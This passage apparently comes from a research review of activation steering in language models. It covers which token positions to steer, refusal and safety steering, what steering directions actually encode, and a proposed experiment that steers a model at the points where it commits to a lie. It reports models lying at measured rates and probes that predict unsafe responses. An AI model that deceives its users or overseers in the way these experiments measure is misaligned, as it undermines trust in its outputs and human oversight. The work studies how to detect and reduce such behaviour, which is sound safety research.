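"In the last quarter" is a coarse measure that hardly varied between models, so it was unlikely to predict anything. Agarwal and colleagues propose that a better predictor is whether a layer always pushes towards minus (easy to steer) or amplifies whichever sign the model has chosen (hard to steer). Their results don't fit this well, because Llama-3.3-70B, their clearest amplifier, had the highest flip rate on the calculus problems. Steering also removed minus signs whether or not they were errors, including 95% of the correct ones on Llama's matrix problems.

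Some measurements do predict where steering works. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 between steering success and a measure of how directly a layer's state translates into the right output word. Both quantities concern the probability of particular words, so the correlation is less surprising than it would be if the measure predicted the outcome of a whole reply. The improved probes in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* use only directions with a large measured effect on the same position and the next seven. Both methods measure influence on the output, while ordinary localization only tests whether information is present.

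### One position can stand in for many

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, show mathematically why steering one position can imitate steering several. If a researcher pushes several positions with strength λ, the output of an attention head at a later position changes by

λ × total attention on the steered positions × the push as it appears in the values

If the researcher pushes only position j, with strength β, the change is β × attention on j × the same push. The two are equal when

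β = λ × total attention on the steered positions / attention on j

When k positions receive equal attention, steering only one of them takes k times the strength needed to get the same effect by steering all of them. If two positions receive 1/4 and 3/4 of the attention, steering only the first takes 4 times the strength, and steering only the second takes 4/3 times.

The match is exact only if the attention weights stay the same, but a push changes the keys and so can redirect attention. Zhu and Zhu prove that the resulting error is at most proportional to how much the push changes the attention score. Their bound also grows with the square of the strengths, so a very strong push is a riskier substitute than a moderate one. When they compared steering one token with steering 128 tokens in OLMo 3 7B, the predicted strength gave the smallest average difference in the attention output of the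 strengths they tried.

For refusal, steering seems to depend little on changes in attention weights. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered three models towards or away from refusing while freezing every attention score at its unsteered value. This made steering only 8.83% less effective. Steering therefore mostly changes the content that attention heads pass on, not where they attend, and in that case steering at one position can replace steering at several.

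The equation covers only one attention head reading a fixed text. Other heads distribute their attention differently, so no single steering strength can match the effect in all of them, and in free generation steering also changes the words. Even so, if steering at one position can reproduce the effect of steering at another, then successful steering at a position is poor evidence that the model decides there.

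Zhu and Zhu also measured behaviour in four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on five tasks including refusal and politeness. Steering one or five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt, often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to accuracy on other problems. It could even change the format of a model's final answer after a stretch of unsteered reasoning. This makes it less likely that a refusal signal always needs to be re-applied at every token, which Kompella and Mahajan's results seemed to suggest. Zhu and Zhu did not try steering equally few tokens later in the reply, so their results don't show whether the start is the best place to steer.

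A fair comparison also has to allow for how strong a push each set of positions can tolerate. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) raised the strength until the text began to break down:

| Positions steered | Highest usable strength, Gemma | Highest usable strength, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 3 | 3 |
| Every prompt token | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
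| Every output token | 50 | 80 |

The number of steered positions can't be the only reason for these differences, since steering every output token allowed the same steering strength as steering a single prompt token. Neighbouring positions can also respond differently. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), steering the next-to-last prompt token of a small Llama model changed its output more than steering the last one. This difference shrank when the steering direction came from a classifier instead of a difference of averages.

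### What the push acts on

Cheng and colleagues traced the effect of refusal steering through whole replies. They fed each steered reply back to the model, found the tokens where the steered and unsteered versions would have chosen different next words, and estimated how much each link between components contributed to the difference at those tokens. Between 8% and 11% of the links were enough to recover 85% of the effect. Directions trained in three different ways relied on largely the same links, even though the directions were not very similar (cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42). *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* found the effect less concentrated among the components that feed into the refusal direction, with 28% to 48% of them needed to reproduce 88% to 101% of it. Because Cheng and colleagues averaged their scores over positions, their results show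 which parts of the network contribute to the steering effect but not which tokens matter.

Another approach starts from complete replies and asks which attention heads make them more likely. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, ran a model on paired prompts, such as a request to answer in prose and the same request in verse. They copied one head's output from the verse run into the prose run and calculated

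score of the head = log p(verse reply) − log p(prose reply), both given the prose prompt and the copied output

They then steered the highest-scoring heads. When they used a difference of averages to induce refusal in Qwen-14B, the average success rate was 0.46, compared with 0.20 for heads chosen by probes and 0.25 for random heads. Their table shows clear exceptions to the advantage over probes, which they describe as consistent. Probes did slightly better for refusal in OLMo-13B (0.58 against 0.55), and much better for verse in Qwen-14B under another steering method (0.45 against 0.20). A researcher could score positions in the same way, but the score would depend on two particular replies, not on how often the model refuses.

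A steering direction may not represent what its name suggests. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built directions from multiple-choice questions in which A stood for taboo behaviour, B for normal and C for expected. They then reassigned the letters. On this dataset, the directions mostly kept favouring the old letter over the one that now had the intended meaning. With one reassignment, steering raised the old letter's lead by 3.00 on a log-probability scale and lowered the lead of the letter with the intended meaning by 0.33. The pattern held when the options were relabelled X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3, but on another set of moral judgements, meaning had a larger effect than the letter.

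Taking the direction from a position before the answer options removed most of the letter effect. A direction taken just before a model lies could likewise contain the wording of that lie, so steering with it might suppress that one sentence without making the model more honest.

### The closest experiment

Zhang and colleagues tried to make reasoning models respond safely to harmful requests by pushing the hidden state once, at a single token near the start of the chain of thought. The model then wrote everything else without steering. This isolates a position much better than the tool-call experiments did, where steering continued through the reasoning. A response counted as safe only if a separate safety model approved both the reasoning and the answer. Without steering, about 29% of responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B were safe. The table gives the gain in percentage points:

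| Token pushed | Direction trained for that token | Direction trained for the third token |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 40.9 | 55.2 |
| Third | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 0.0 | 45.4 |
| Fifth | −1.8 | 27.5 |

The right-hand column shows that steering at the fourth token works well with the direction trained at the third. The drop at the fourth token in the middle column therefore came from training's failure to find a good direction there, and isn't evidence that the model decides at the third token and can't be steered afterwards. With the third token's direction, the gain declined more gradually, to between 8.3 and 12.2 points at the seventh to ninth tokens.

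Over the same positions, a probe became better at predicting unsafe responses. Its AUROC rose from 0.648 on the prompt alone to 0.750 at the fifth token, but steering there was only about half as effective as at the second token. Choosing the position where the probe was most accurate would therefore have meant steering too late.

Nearly all of the effect came from changing one word. The model typically begins "Okay, so I'm", and steering at "so" changed the next token from "I" to "the" in 94% of cases. Swapping in "the" without steering produced about 98% of the gain. Steering produced essentially none of the gain when the model was forced to keep its original next token. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that small differences in the same model's first sentence could separate refusal from compliance.

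The result also illustrates that a good place to steer need not be a commitment point. If the model almost always writes "I" after "Okay, so", the commitment profile can't jump there, even though steering there works very well.

All nine positions are in the opening words, so the experiment can't show what happens at a decision hundreds of tokens later. The best position also moved when the researchers made the model begin with a neutral phrase such as "First,", so the third token is not inherently the best place to steer. The gains were small in Qwen3-8B, a model not distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but about 80% of its responses were already safe, which left less room for improvement.

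Other experiments on timing give mixed results. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering a model into step-by-step reasoning improved its maths more when done early. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) compared steering before the first step of an arithmetic problem, before every step, and at additional points too. More frequent steering changed more answers, but mainly for the worse. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) steered an agent at the step where its hidden states best predicted how consistently it would behave. The agent became more consistent on two of five questions and no more consistent on the other three.

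*VERS* (2026) has the best-matched comparison, though it aimed to shorten reasoning rather than make it safer. It paused steering at about 28% of the possible places, chosen by a probe in one condition and at random in the other. Probe-chosen pauses gave 86.75% accuracy and saved 20.1% of tokens, while random pauses gave 87.75% accuracy and saved 29.5%.

### How a direct test would work

To test this directly, a researcher would first use resampling to find commitment points, where the rate of lying jumps, then check each jump with fresh continuations, because the largest measured jumps are partly luck. They would steer, say, 20 tokens starting at the beginning of the commitment sentence. Other conditions would use the same direction and strength on 20 earlier tokens, 20 later ones, 20 random ones (which Eshraghi and colleagues found to be a strong baseline for toxicity) and 20 chosen by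 a rule such as high entropy. The researcher would then sample many continuations in each condition and compare how often the model lies.

Each condition needs its own unsteered control. In the backup example, restarting just before the ticket sentence cuts the rate of lies from 62% to 15% without any steering. If we compared a steered restart with the original run, we would wrongly attribute that drop to steering. Merrill and Srivastava avoided this mistake by comparing steered and unsteered continuations. The starting rates also limit the possible effect, since a rate of 15% can't fall by 20 percentage points.

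The model must be free to write its own words while the researcher steers it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, steering did almost nothing unless it changed the next word. A test that kept the original text fixed during the steered stretch would be simpler and would give all conditions the same words, but it might therefore find no effect anywhere.

Choosing the steering direction is harder. Using a separate direction for each position can create a false decision point, as happened at the fourth token. Using a single direction taken from commitment sentences, as Merrill and Srivastava did, may give those sentences an advantage. The fairest solution is to try every direction at every position, at several strengths, and measure how far each intervention moves the hidden state.

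Generating enough samples would be feasible. Distinguishing an 11-point fall in deception from a 5-point fall by three standard errors would take about 2,500 continuations for each of four rates, two steered and two unsteered, if all four are near 50%. Five steered conditions with their controls would need 25,000 continuations, or roughly 24 million tokens at the average length in Merrill and Srivastava's games. Trying several directions and strengths would multiply that figure, but locating the jumps took several thousand times as many tokens, and Merrill and Srivastava plan to release that data for safety research.
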